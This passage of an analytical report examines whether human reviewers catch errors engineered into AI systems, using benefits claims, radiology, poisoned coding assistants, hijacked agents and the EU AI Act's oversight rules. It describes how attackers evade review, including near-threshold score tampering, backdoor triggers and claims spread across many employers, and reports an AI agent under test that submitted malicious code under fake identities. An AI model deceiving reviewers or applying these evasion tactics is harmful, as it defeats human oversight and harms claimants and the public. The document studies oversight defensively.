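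This result does not show that awareness failed, because everyone with the generic model received the warning, leaving no unwarned group for comparison. Participants also did not follow either model closely. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Participants' pay depended on how the chosen applicant performed, which the generic model predicted more accurately, so they had a financial reason to use it despite the warning.

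In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The obstacle was their reluctance to act rather than a failure to look. The discrimination was also not an engineered error, since the screen displayed the model's grades for gender and nationality, which an attacker would have hidden.

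An earlier experiment with radiologists is the clearest demonstration of over-reliance among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figure for very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

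Whether experience protects people completely is less clear. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. False alarms strongly influenced the inexperienced readers, but the very experienced ones rated the same share of scans as unremarkable with and without AI. That result comes from only 30 readings in each condition, and the AI's mistakes were false alarms, which point the reader to a spot that an expert can check.

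AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the share of cancers found by the median reader fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Reviewers could miss errors planted as approvals in the same way, because a recommendation to approve suggests there is nothing to find and gives them nothing specific to check.

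Dratsch and colleagues came closer than most researchers to imitating an attacker, because their system built up trust before it gave wrong advice. But they planted errors only in the suggestions and used genuine X-rays, so a radiologist who ignored the system could still get the right answer from the image, as the very experienced ones did nearly half the time. Ignoring the system would not help a reviewer checking a forged payslip, because the document itself would be false.

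## When a reviewer can see an engineered error

A reviewer can catch an engineered error only if the error itself is visible, but the tampering behind it need not be. Someone can alter a photograph of an elephant so slightly that viewers dismiss the change as noise, and an image classifier (a system that names what a picture shows) may then confidently label it a clock. A reviewer who compares the label with the photograph still sees an elephant, and can tell that the label is wrong without finding the alteration.

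An undetectable alteration to an AI system can cause errors that a reviewer can easily spot. Other engineered errors are hidden from the reviewer, and whether an error is visible usually depends on what the reviewer can compare the output with. People debating human review often assume that an undetectable alteration always causes an undetectable error.

### Invisible alterations and obvious errors

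The altered payslip in the benefits office, which the system misreads as 900 euros instead of 2,900, resembles the elephant. A reviewer who opens the scan only has to notice that the number on it differs from the one on the screen.

A reviewer can see an engineered error only if they have the system's input as well as its output and can do the task without the machine. Most people can read an amount or name an animal, but few can tell from a brain scan whether an artery is bulging. A clerk shown an altered scan would therefore be hardly better off than one who saw only the system's output.

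The alteration must also leave human judgement unaffected, and psychologists have found that it mostly does. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed pairs of nearly identical pictures to 389 people, with no time limit. Both pictures might show the same omelette, one altered so that neural networks leaned towards "cat" and the other so that they leaned towards "truck". The researchers then asked which omelette looked more like a cat.

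With the smallest alteration, which changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, people chose the picture altered towards the named category in 52 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A neural network not used to make the alterations chose that picture in 85.3 per cent of trials. The influence on people was small but consistent, and it grew with the size of the alteration.

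This experiment forced people to choose between pictures that gave them almost no other basis for choosing. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people simply to name what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few errors, even with alterations eight times as large. With alterations twice that size and unlimited time, people confused cats and dogs in 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 8.9 per cent for a control version. Some of that difference may be because the alteration covered parts of the animal.

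Other researchers disagree about how similarly people and machines interpret adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people seldom agreed with the machine's wrong label, and that agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled the choice of pictures and answers. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably predict how a machine will label such pictures. But a person who can predict that a machine will label a picture "clock" may still know that it shows an elephant. Being able to predict the label could also help a reviewer understand a strange output.

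A slight influence on a reviewer's judgment could matter when the decision is close, for instance if an official has to decide whether two blurred photographs show the same person. It is very unlikely to make a reviewer read 2,900 as 900. Nobody appears to have tested the effect on officials, and Veerabadran and colleagues did not test practical consequences.

### Errors that the file does not reveal

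If the reviewer's screen shows only the extracted figure and not the scan, even a well-trained reviewer can't detect the error that the same altered payslip causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the ability to detect the relevant cues among the preconditions for monitoring an AI system, and adds that a badly designed interface or too little time can prevent detection.

Forged evidence is harder for a reviewer to detect because it misleads the person and the AI system in the same way. The reviewer can spot a forged payslip only if it contains a mistake, such as the wrong tax rate, or if information from another source contradicts it. The reviewer would have the same difficulty without the AI system.

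The file often contains no right answer against which a reviewer can check a score or prediction. Suppose a lender's system estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender approves anyone above 0.80. Somebody tampers with the model so that one applicant scores 0.82 instead of 0.78. A loan officer who reads the whole application can't say that 0.82 is wrong, because two careful experts' estimates might differ by more than 0.04. The outcome won't show whether the score was wrong either, because the lender should expect 18 of every 100 borrowers with a score of 0.82 to fail to repay.

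The loan officer is more likely to notice the error if the attacker has to change the score by a large amount. An applicant with several recent defaults and a score of 0.95 would surprise an experienced lender. So an attacker who can choose the applicant will tend to pick one just below the threshold, who needs only a small, unremarkable change.

A backdoor produces errors only when its trigger is present. These errors are rare, but a reviewer may still be able to spot them, because the payslip may show that the claim should fail. The trigger helps the attacker mainly by keeping the system reliable the rest of the time. A reviewer who has used the system for months without seeing it contradict a payslip has little reason to read this one carefully.

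### Sensitivity and suspicion

The number of errors a reviewer catches is a poor measure on its own, because it depends both on how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and on how readily they reject anything. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50 engineered errors in the benefits office, but would be useless because they would also reject every correct recommendation.

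In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose studying human oversight with signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. They distinguish people's sensitivity, meaning how well they can detect errors, from their response bias, meaning how readily they report an error on given evidence. The reviewer's criterion is how suspicious they must be before they reject an output.

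In this theory, every recommendation leaves the reviewer with a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. Wrong recommendations tend to leave stronger impressions than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, because an honest claim can look odd and a dishonest one can look fine. The reviewer rejects whatever looks more suspicious than their criterion. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the two peaks measures the reviewer's sensitivity. Psychologists write it as d′, pronounced "d-prime", and calculate it as follows:

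d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A reviewer who rejects correct and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

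Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 per cent of accidentally wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of correct ones (the figures are invented). Then d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 − (−1.28) ≈ 2.1, so the reviewer is fairly good at spotting ordinary errors.

Suppose d′ is only 0.3 for the engineered errors, because the attackers have made their claims look routine. The reviewer's criterion has not changed, so they still reject 10 per cent of correct recommendations. The formula gives z(hit rate) = 0.3 − 1.28 = −0.98, which corresponds to a hit rate of 16 per cent. The reviewer catches about 8 of the 50 errors, compared with 5 if they rejected one file in ten at random.

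An office that had tested this reviewer only on ordinary errors would expect them to catch 40 of the 50. The test result would be accurate for ordinary errors, but these 50 are of a different kind.

The reviewer could respond by becoming more suspicious. If they rejected 30 per cent of correct recommendations, they would catch more engineered errors, 41 per cent or about 21 of the 50. But assuming for simplicity that the other 9,950 recommendations are all correct, they would also wrongly reject about 2,985 of them instead of 995. Each wrongful rejection either denies an honest claimant their money or requires someone to examine the claim again. At 40 claims a day, re-examining the extra 1,990 would take about 50 working days a month, in return for catching about a dozen more engineered errors.

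Greater suspicion would not make the rejected files a better place to look for attacks either. The share containing an engineered error would fall from roughly one in 120 to about one in 150.

Better evidence has a very different effect from suspicion. Suppose again that 20 of the 50 engineered errors are altered scans, and that the reviewer starts comparing every scan with the extracted figure. They catch 18 of those 20 and, as before, 16 per cent of the other 30, or about 23 in total. If the comparison causes no false alarms, wrong rejections do not increase, and the reviewer's d′ for all 50 errors rises from 0.3 to about 1.2.

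| Reviewer's approach | Engineered errors caught, out of 50 | Correct recommendations rejected, out of 9,950 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual level of suspicion | 8 | 995 |
| More suspicion, same evidence | 21 | 2,985 |
| Usual suspicion, and compares every scan | 23 | 995 |

Closer attention can therefore raise sensitivity, but only if there is a cue to notice. If all 50 errors came from well-forged payslips, rereading each one would not help reviewers catch them. A warning about automation bias might make reviewers look at more scans, or it might only make them uneasy about everything. An office that recorded only the errors they caught could not tell which had happened.

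All these rates are invented, and real impressions may not follow two bell curves. Still, researchers have begun to measure review using signal detection. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments that used it to study how the design of on-screen information affects how well people validate facts extracted by AI, a task very like checking the income from a payslip.

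### Why people miss rare errors

The engineered errors occur in one in 200 claims, and people tend to miss rare things even when nobody has hidden them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes how Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching for a target among other objects were much more likely to miss it when targets were rare. Later researchers found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff too.

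*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in 10 per cent of searches or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. The screeners' figure comes from undercover tests in which investigators tried to get banned items past them, so concealment probably contributed as well as rarity.

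Part of the explanation is that people reasonably want stronger evidence of something unlikely. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much stronger. Suppose that one recommendation in 200 is wrong and that a missed error is exactly as bad as a wrong rejection. Before the reviewer with a d′ of 2.1 opens a file, the odds are 199 to 1 that the recommendation is correct, so they should reject it only if the evidence in the file outweighs those odds. This reviewer is good at the task, but over 10,000 recommendations they would make the fewest mistakes by approving almost everything, catching about 4 of the 50 errors and wrongly rejecting about 2 correct recommendations.

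An office would normally regard a missed error as worse than a wrong rejection that a colleague can correct. If it is 100 times as bad, the best policy for the same reviewer is to catch 77 per cent of the errors and reject 8 per cent of the correct recommendations, which is close to the invented reviewer's behaviour. But if d′ is 0.3, the best policy under the same weighting is to reject only about 70 correct recommendations and catch fewer than one of the 50 errors, because evidence this weak rarely justifies a rejection.

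Researchers have mostly described the low-prevalence effect in these terms. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) statistically analyse many earlier experiments and examine the effect as a shift in people's criterion. They point out that cancers and banned items are present in well under 1 per cent of the cases that real screeners see.

Drifting attention may matter more than how much evidence a reviewer demands. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10 or 50 per cent of searches, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to drifting attention. A reviewer who demands too much evidence might respond to a change in incentives, but one whose mind has wandered is not weighing the evidence at all.

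The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of searches with frequent targets and telling people how they had done. This also increased false alarms, so it may have worked largely by making people more suspicious.

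Reviewers may do worse than these experiments suggest, because people in a visual search usually know what the target looks like, whereas a caseworker doesn't know what an engineered error will look like. But reviewers also come across accidental errors, which may keep them more alert than someone who sees one wrong recommendation a week. Attackers can also influence how often reviewers see errors. A group that spreads 50 claims over a month gives reviewers less practice than one that submits all 50 in a day.

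### Passport photographs that match two people

The closest research on forged evidence concerns photographs on identity documents. A face morph blends two people's faces into one image that resembles both. If an authority prints a morph in a passport, both people may be able to travel on it. An officer who inspects the paper and the security printing will find nothing wrong, because the document is genuine.

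Better document security has encouraged this kind of fraud, which is much harder for a checker to see than an altered passport. Modern passports contain features such as patterns that appear only under special light, and Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting morphed passport photos*, explain that fraudsters now concentrate on obtaining real documents under false pretences because an altered one is likely to be noticed.

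The remaining check is to compare the photograph with the traveller or with older photographs. *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* notes that people find it very difficult to match two pictures of a stranger, and just as difficult to compare a photograph with a live person. Professional experience may not help much. *Face morphing attacks* cites a study in which trained passport officers performed about as well as untrained university students. An officer could therefore examine a morph carefully and still accept it.

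Training can improve detection if it teaches people a real cue. *Individual differences in face perception and person recognition* summarises results from Robertson and colleagues showing that people differ in how well they spot morphs and that training helps. After training, people who were better at spotting morphs also tended to be better at noticing that two ordinary photographs showed different people. But the benefit depends on flaws that a more skilful forger can remove. *Face morphing attacks* reports experiments with higher-quality morphs, in which people remained error-prone and training did not improve their performance.

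Choosing reviewers who are good at recognizing faces won't necessarily solve the problem. *Individual differences in face perception and person recognition* also describes research showing that people differ widely in their ability to spot hyper-realistic masks. That ability was unrelated to their other face-matching skills, so a test on photographs would not identify the staff who are best at noticing masks like those used to try to fool ID.me.

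### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

In software development, researchers have tampered with the AI system itself and then watched professionals use it. For *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten used a tool that wrote code from an English description, ten used a tool that suggested how to complete a line, and ten had no AI tool. Without telling the developers, the researchers had poisoned both tools to suggest insecure code for the study's three tasks.

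The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, fetch records from a database and look up a website's numerical address. The suggested code worked, so a developer who only ran it would see the expected result, but the weakness was visible in the code itself. For example, the encryption key looked random but was a fixed string written into the program, where anyone who obtained the code could read it.

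| Weakness | Accepted from the tool that wrote code | Accepted from the tool that completed lines | Made by developers without a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption method | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Insecure database query | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Insecure address lookup | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The comparison with the developers who had no tool helps to separate misplaced trust from lack of knowledge. Nine of those ten wrote an insecure database query, so most developers would probably have missed that weakness however little they trusted the assistant. Only two of them wrote an insecure address lookup, while seven of the ten who used the code-writing tool accepted one, so the tool probably introduced a weakness that about half its users would otherwise have avoided. However, writing code is a different task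 from reviewing it, and ten people per group is a small sample.

Security expertise did not reliably protect the developers. Twelve of the 30 worked mainly in security, and eight of these had a poisoned tool. None of the eight used a safe encryption key, although two of the twelve other developers with a poisoned tool did. In interviews afterwards, most of the security specialists knew about the kinds of weakness involved, but said they had concentrated on making the program work because time was short. One had tried to generate a proper random key, ran into errors, and accepted the tool's fixed key.

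The developers whose tool only completed lines did better partly because they started with examples from the internet. Several pasted in complete pieces of code, so the tool had no chance to make its suggestion. They avoided it by luck rather than by detecting an error, and most of the group still ended up with insecure encryption keys.

Developers may miss security errors even when nobody has poisoned the AI assistant. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a test in which 44 professional developers completed security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an ordinary commercial assistant. None produced a fully secure solution in either condition. The researchers had told participants that their code would be evaluated for security, but only a few explicitly considered security while using Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished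 code was insecure. An attacker who hides such an error exploits an existing weakness in human review.

People sometimes catch deliberate attacks on code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which an AI agent under test submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused the code.

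### People whose AI agent works against them

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that somebody has hijacked their AI agent, a system that carries out several steps on its own. The experiment was much larger than those with programmers. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine realistic tasks with an agent's help, such as choosing the best job candidate from a set of CVs or preparing a medical report. In every case the researchers had tampered with something the agent relied on, such as a document, its memory or one of its tools.

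The researchers did not tell participants to look for attacks. After the tasks, they asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants who had seen only a general warning at the start noticed something in 8.6 per cent of cases and correctly described the attack in 2.7 per cent. They noticed only 7.3 per cent of the attacks in the medical task, even though they considered it the most serious.

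A reminder next to every answer raised the share of people who noticed something to 20 per cent. An alert that interrupted the work and required a response raised it to 25 per cent, and 17.2 per cent could then identify the attack. Li and colleagues give conflicting figures for the number of people in each group, so the exact differences are uncertain.

The alert helped most where participants could easily check the answer. The share who noticed something rose from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a web search task and from 6.3 to 40 per cent in a cover-letter task, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent in a travel-booking task, where people had to compare several details. This fits the distinction between suspicion and sensitivity, because an interruption can prompt people to check an answer without giving them the evidence they need to judge it.

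This is difficult to apply to engineered errors. The alert appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, so the researchers' software had to determine when to show it. An office whose system could recognise engineered errors that reliably would hardly need a reviewer to find them. A subtle attack would probably trigger no alert, and the reviewer might take the absence of one as reassurance. Participants who missed an attack despite reminders or alerts often said they trusted the agents more afterwards, and some took the warnings as a sign of a well-designed system.

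Technical expertise gave no clear advantage here either. Under the general warning, participants with advanced technical expertise noticed something in 6.8 per cent of cases and other participants in 9.6 per cent, a small difference between groups of modest size. Li and colleagues suggest that experts checked the quality of the agent's work but assumed the agent had produced it honestly.

Noticing something odd is also a weaker response than stopping the work, and a person may recall a doubt only when a researcher asks about it. The experiment therefore probably overstates how many attacks the participants would have prevented. But it may understate how well benefits reviewers would do, because they know that checking is their job, while these participants were trying to finish a task with the help of somebody else's agent.

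Neither Li and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues measured how often people reject the work of a system that has not been tampered with. Every task that Li and colleagues report contained an attack, so the 25 per cent who noticed something after an interruption might have been just as doubtful about an untampered agent. Without a false-alarm rate, it is impossible to calculate d′ from these results, or to know whether the alerts made people better at recognising an attack or only more inclined to suspect one.

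## The argument that oversight mandates fail against attackers

Reviewers often miss deliberate errors, but that alone does not show that a law requiring review fails. A critic who wants to reach that conclusion needs something like the following argument:

1. Oversight mandates protect people by having a person notice the system's errors.
2. A reviewer can notice an error only if something they can see would look different had the output been correct.
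3. An attacker who knows about the review can remove that difference.
4. The law does not require anyone to show that reviewers detect errors of this kind.

The argument could support a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak one is that an organisation can comply with a mandate and still have no protection against engineered errors. The strong one is that mandates give no protection against such errors, or even do harm. The weak conclusion is much easier to defend because it holds even if attackers fool reviewers only some of the time.

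### Evidence from ordinary mistakes

Much of the criticism of human review does not concern attackers. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen rely on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

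Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that most research suggests people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States regularly overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased detention. Green also mentions a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a risk assessment tool.

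The second flaw is that if the review does not work, requiring it gives the public a "false sense of security" about a system that perhaps nobody should be using. The requirement also lets agency leaders and software companies shift the blame to front-line staff.

Reviewers who miss accidental errors are often even more likely to miss errors designed to escape them. But much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and a judge has no right answer in the file to check these against. A benefits reviewer who opens the altered payslip can compare it with the machine's output. An engineered error can therefore be easier to catch than an ordinary one if the attacker designed it to fool the machine and not the person.

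Authors who focus on attackers tend to ask how much of a system its supervisor understands. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) considers AI agents that change software or security settings while people approve their actions. He argues that attackers exploit the gap between what these agents do and what any responsible person understands of it. He doesn't conclude that supervision is pointless, since nobody has ever fully understood a large computer system. He considers partial understanding acceptable under conditions that include evidence people can inspect, an assigned responsible person, and a practical way to intervene.

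### What a reviewer does besides noticing errors

One objection to the argument's starting point is that mandates also secure a power to override the system, a person who is responsible, and a right to contest the result. Crootof, Kaminski and Price's law review article *Humans in the Loop* (2023) lists nine purposes that a human in an automated decision might serve. The person can correct errors, act as a backstop when the system fails, give reasons, respect the dignity of those affected, or answer for the decision. They can also signal that somebody has done something, slow the process down, preserve a job, or connect the system with its users.

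Crootof and colleagues neither favour nor oppose human involvement in general, and they argue from ordinary failures rather than deliberate attacks. They complain that lawmakers rarely say what purpose the human is meant to serve, which makes it impossible to tell whether adding one has worked. They call one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old lists of what men and machines are each "better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a human to make up for it, without considering the new problems that the combination creates.

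Michigan's experience with automated fraud detection supports human review, though only up to a point. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to identify benefit fraud and charge people with it automatically. An audit later found that 93 per cent of its findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the finding. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole improvement. Even with review, nearly half of the accusations were false, although nobody had tried to deceive the reviewers.

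Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, give a qualified defence of human oversight, also based on ordinary errors and bias. They argue that oversight supports fairness because a person can reduce errors and discrimination, can be held to account when the AI system cannot, and can respond with empathy to individual circumstances. For example, a teacher who talks to a failing student may discover an undiagnosed learning disability that a grading system would never consider. They accept that reviewers may trust the system too much or lack time and knowledge, but still regard oversight as a useful extra safeguard. They conclude that the AI Act only partly achieves these aims, for reasons including how it divides duties between providers and deployers and its lack of rules on how long oversight should last.

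Some of these purposes do not help against an approval that an attacker has engineered. A reviewer can write a courteous and well-reasoned letter granting a forged claim. The power to override does nothing until someone doubts the recommendation, although an office can halt the system after a warning from elsewhere. The right to contest helps a wrongly refused claimant, who can spot the error without the reviewer's help.

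Human review can limit an attack even if reviewers notice nothing, because it slows decisions down. The benefits office needs about 12 reviewers, each signing 40 claims a day, to handle 10,000 claims a month, so it can issue about 480 decisions a day. Suppose someone tampers with the model so that it recommends approving every claim, and the provider sends a warning two days later. With reviewers, at most about 960 decisions would have gone out. Without them, the system could have decided every claim in the backlog. But review also makes honest claimants wait longer, even when there is no attack.

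### Whether a deceived reviewer is a responsible person

Securing a responsible person is harder than it looks. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a paper by researchers in law, philosophy, psychology and computer science, argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that they can do something that reduces the risk, such as refusing a claim;
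- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to see the risk and choose the right action;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a hopelessly dull job can prevent;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A reviewer can meet the conditions to varying degrees and needs only enough knowledge for the task. They developed the conditions with ordinary risks in mind, but the conditions apply equally well to attacks.

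A reviewer who faces a well-forged payslip can refuse the claim, and may be alert and want to stop fraud, but lacks epistemic access because they cannot tell that the payslip is forged. On this account, they are not morally responsible for approving the claim, so the mandate fails to provide a responsible person precisely when the attacker succeeds. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than those who had a choice.

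A deceived reviewer can still say what was on the screen and why they signed, which may help an investigator trace the attack. This is a smaller benefit than having someone to hold responsible. It also raises Elish's concern about moral crumple zones, because an organisation can easily blame a person who can explain a decision.

Human review mandates slow decisions down and allow an office to act on outside warnings. Apart from these effects, they stop an engineered error only if the reviewer or someone else notices it.

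### Patterns across many claims

A single reviewer with a single file can, almost as a matter of logic, notice only an error that leaves some visible difference. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list of abilities in Article 14(4) of the AI Act covers understanding the system's output but does not mention its input. This matters for the altered payslip, where the only visible difference is between the input and the system's interpretation of it.

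Much of the criticism from Green and from Crootof and colleagues does not apply to a person who monitors thousands of decisions, because both define the human they discuss as someone involved in a particular decision. Article 14 calls for some monitoring, which may reveal errors in the totals that cannot be seen in any single file.

How visible an attack is depends on what the office counts. Suppose an attack adds 50 approvals a month at an office that normally approves 7,000 of its 10,000 monthly claims. Even if claims varied only by chance, approvals would exceed 7,050 in about one month in seven, so the extra 50 would hardly stand out in the monthly total.

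Counting claims by employer would work better if the attackers had used the same employer many times. Suppose an employer usually appears in 60 claims a month, and 30 engineered claims raise this to 90. Chance alone would produce such a jump for that employer less than once in a thousand months. The likeliest explanation would be something ordinary, such as a factory closure, but a phone call could confirm or rule that out. If the 30 claims named 30 different employers, no count would rise by more than one, so monitoring protects best against attacks that repeat the same details.

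### Complaints as a way of finding errors

A complaint brings in someone who knows the facts, such as a claimant whose income the system has misread. The official who reconsiders the case can correct the decision without suspecting tampering.

Suppose the attackers cause 50 wrong refusals instead of 50 wrong approvals, and each wronged claimant has a one in ten chance of complaining, independently of the others. The office would receive five complaints on average, and the chance of receiving at least one would be over 99 per cent. But staff could detect the attack from these complaints only by comparing them, and they might instead correct each refusal as an ordinary mistake without looking for the others.

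Green objects that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many of them don't know about the right or lack the means to use it, and the remedy can be slow. Michigan's MIDAS system, for example, sent questionnaires to online or other mailboxes that people often did not check, and when they failed to reply, the agency began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The system made so many errors, without any attacker, that the state eventually reversed 44,000 fraud cases.

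Complaints fail when an error benefits the person who would have to complain, as in the 50 approvals, unless the decision also harms someone else who finds out. The victim of a stolen identity may discover the fraud when applying for benefits, and an employer may hear that somebody has invented a job there. In recruitment, an engineered error that puts one applicant at the top of the list pushes the others down, but rejected applicants usually see only their own results and have little reason to suspect anything.

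Complaints therefore protect much better against sabotage, in which an attacker wants to harm the people being assessed, than against fraud. For most engineered approvals, someone other than the person affected has to notice the error.

### How much an attacker has to know

Attackers cannot always remove the difference that a reviewer might see. To do so, they have to know what appears on the reviewer's screen and spend time or money on deceiving a person as well as a machine. The people who wore masks to fool ID.me's identity checks clearly did not deceive both. Dykstra notes that attackers also work with incomplete knowledge, but that defenders have to worry about the whole system while an attacker needs to find only one gap.

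How hard it is to fool both the AI system and the human reviewer depends on the kind of evidence. An altered scan that misleads only the system still shows the real income to anyone who opens it, so the attacker depends on nobody doing so. A well-forged payslip misleads both without any knowledge of AI. If the system predicts whether a borrower will repay, the file may contain no right answer, and a reviewer may find nothing in it that contradicts a slightly altered score. The objection that an attacker must fool both is therefore strong where a person can check a fact in the file, but weak where the evidence is false or the output is a matter of judgement.

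Review can also discourage attacks that it would not reliably detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false claim brings in 900 euros a month for a year, or 10,800 euros. A convincing forgery costs 500 euros, and getting caught costs the forger 10,000. If nine out of ten forgeries succeed without review, each attempt earns about 8,200 euros on average. If review cuts the success rate to half, each attempt loses about 100 euros on average, so a forger who knows these odds would not try.

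This deterrent works only if attackers can be punished. An attacker who uses a stolen identity and can't be traced loses only the cost of the forgery when an attempt fails. Even with the reviewer in place, that attacker earns an average of 4,900 euros per attempt and has good reason to keep trying.

An attacker also doesn't have to deceive a reviewer who is on their side. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, acknowledges that designers may be unable to prevent ineffective oversight by people with conflicting interests or ill intentions. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treat human oversight itself as a target for attackers.

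These points show that some attackers can get past review for some kinds of decision, but not that every attacker who knows about the review can.

### What the word "effective" requires someone to show

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and whether the law requires proof of detection depends largely on that word. Sterz and colleagues read it as setting a minimum threshold, meaning that oversight measures must be able to reduce the risks they are meant to reduce. In a dispute, a court would have to examine whether the measures for that system were effective enough, even if the provider had followed a technical standard.

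If courts accept this reading, a provider could have to produce evidence about reviewers as well as about buttons and manuals. That would weaken the critics' argument considerably. But Sterz and colleagues do not settle how effective oversight must be, and a court would also have to decide whether the risks in question include deliberate attacks.

Other critics doubt that anyone could verify whether human review works. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example", partly because it made nobody responsible for the human and the machine as a combined system. They contrasted it with the regulation of railways and nuclear reactors, which has the clear aim of preventing crashes and meltdowns. It is much harder to measure whether a reviewer has protected someone's fundamental rights. The final Act addresses one of their complaints, since Article 26 gives deployers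 their own duties concerning reviewers, but it does not require anyone to measure how many errors those reviewers catch.

Green reports that none of the policies he surveyed, including the GDPR and the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, required an agency to test how people and an algorithm work together before using the algorithm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that UK and EU law focuses on certain ways of involving humans that may not achieve the intended results. When these arrangements fail, the cause is often outside the human's control.

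Another reply is that the AI Act does not rely on human reviewers alone to stop attackers, because Article 15 also requires systems to resist attacks. But a provider can meet that duty by testing the software without a reviewer, so the article does not require evidence that reviewers detect attacks the software fails to stop.

The critics are right that the law, as written, does not require anyone to show that reviewers catch engineered errors. A court ruling or a demanding technical standard could change this. This is the only part of the critics' argument that lawmakers could make false just by rewriting a rule.

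### Why compliance does not prove protection

The weak conclusion holds if there is one realistic attack that a compliant reviewer cannot detect and a legal test that the organisation can still pass. The forged payslip is such an attack, because the benefits office could give trained reviewers time, authority and a well-designed screen and still approve the claim.

This conclusion holds even though many attackers are clumsy and oversight has other purposes, as long as none of those purposes reliably stops the error. An office that catches every mask and altered scan benefits from having reviewers, but its compliance does not show how many forged payslips it has approved.

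Defenders of oversight mandates can accept all of this. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight outright, but their own conditions imply the weak conclusion, because a provider can supply every ability listed in Article 14(4) and still leave the reviewer without epistemic access to a particular attack. Corrêa and colleagues already think the Act only partly supports the purposes they defend.

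The weak conclusion would need revising if the law required evidence that reviewers detect errors. Compliance would then be some evidence of protection, but only against the kinds of error tested.

### Why "no protection" goes too far

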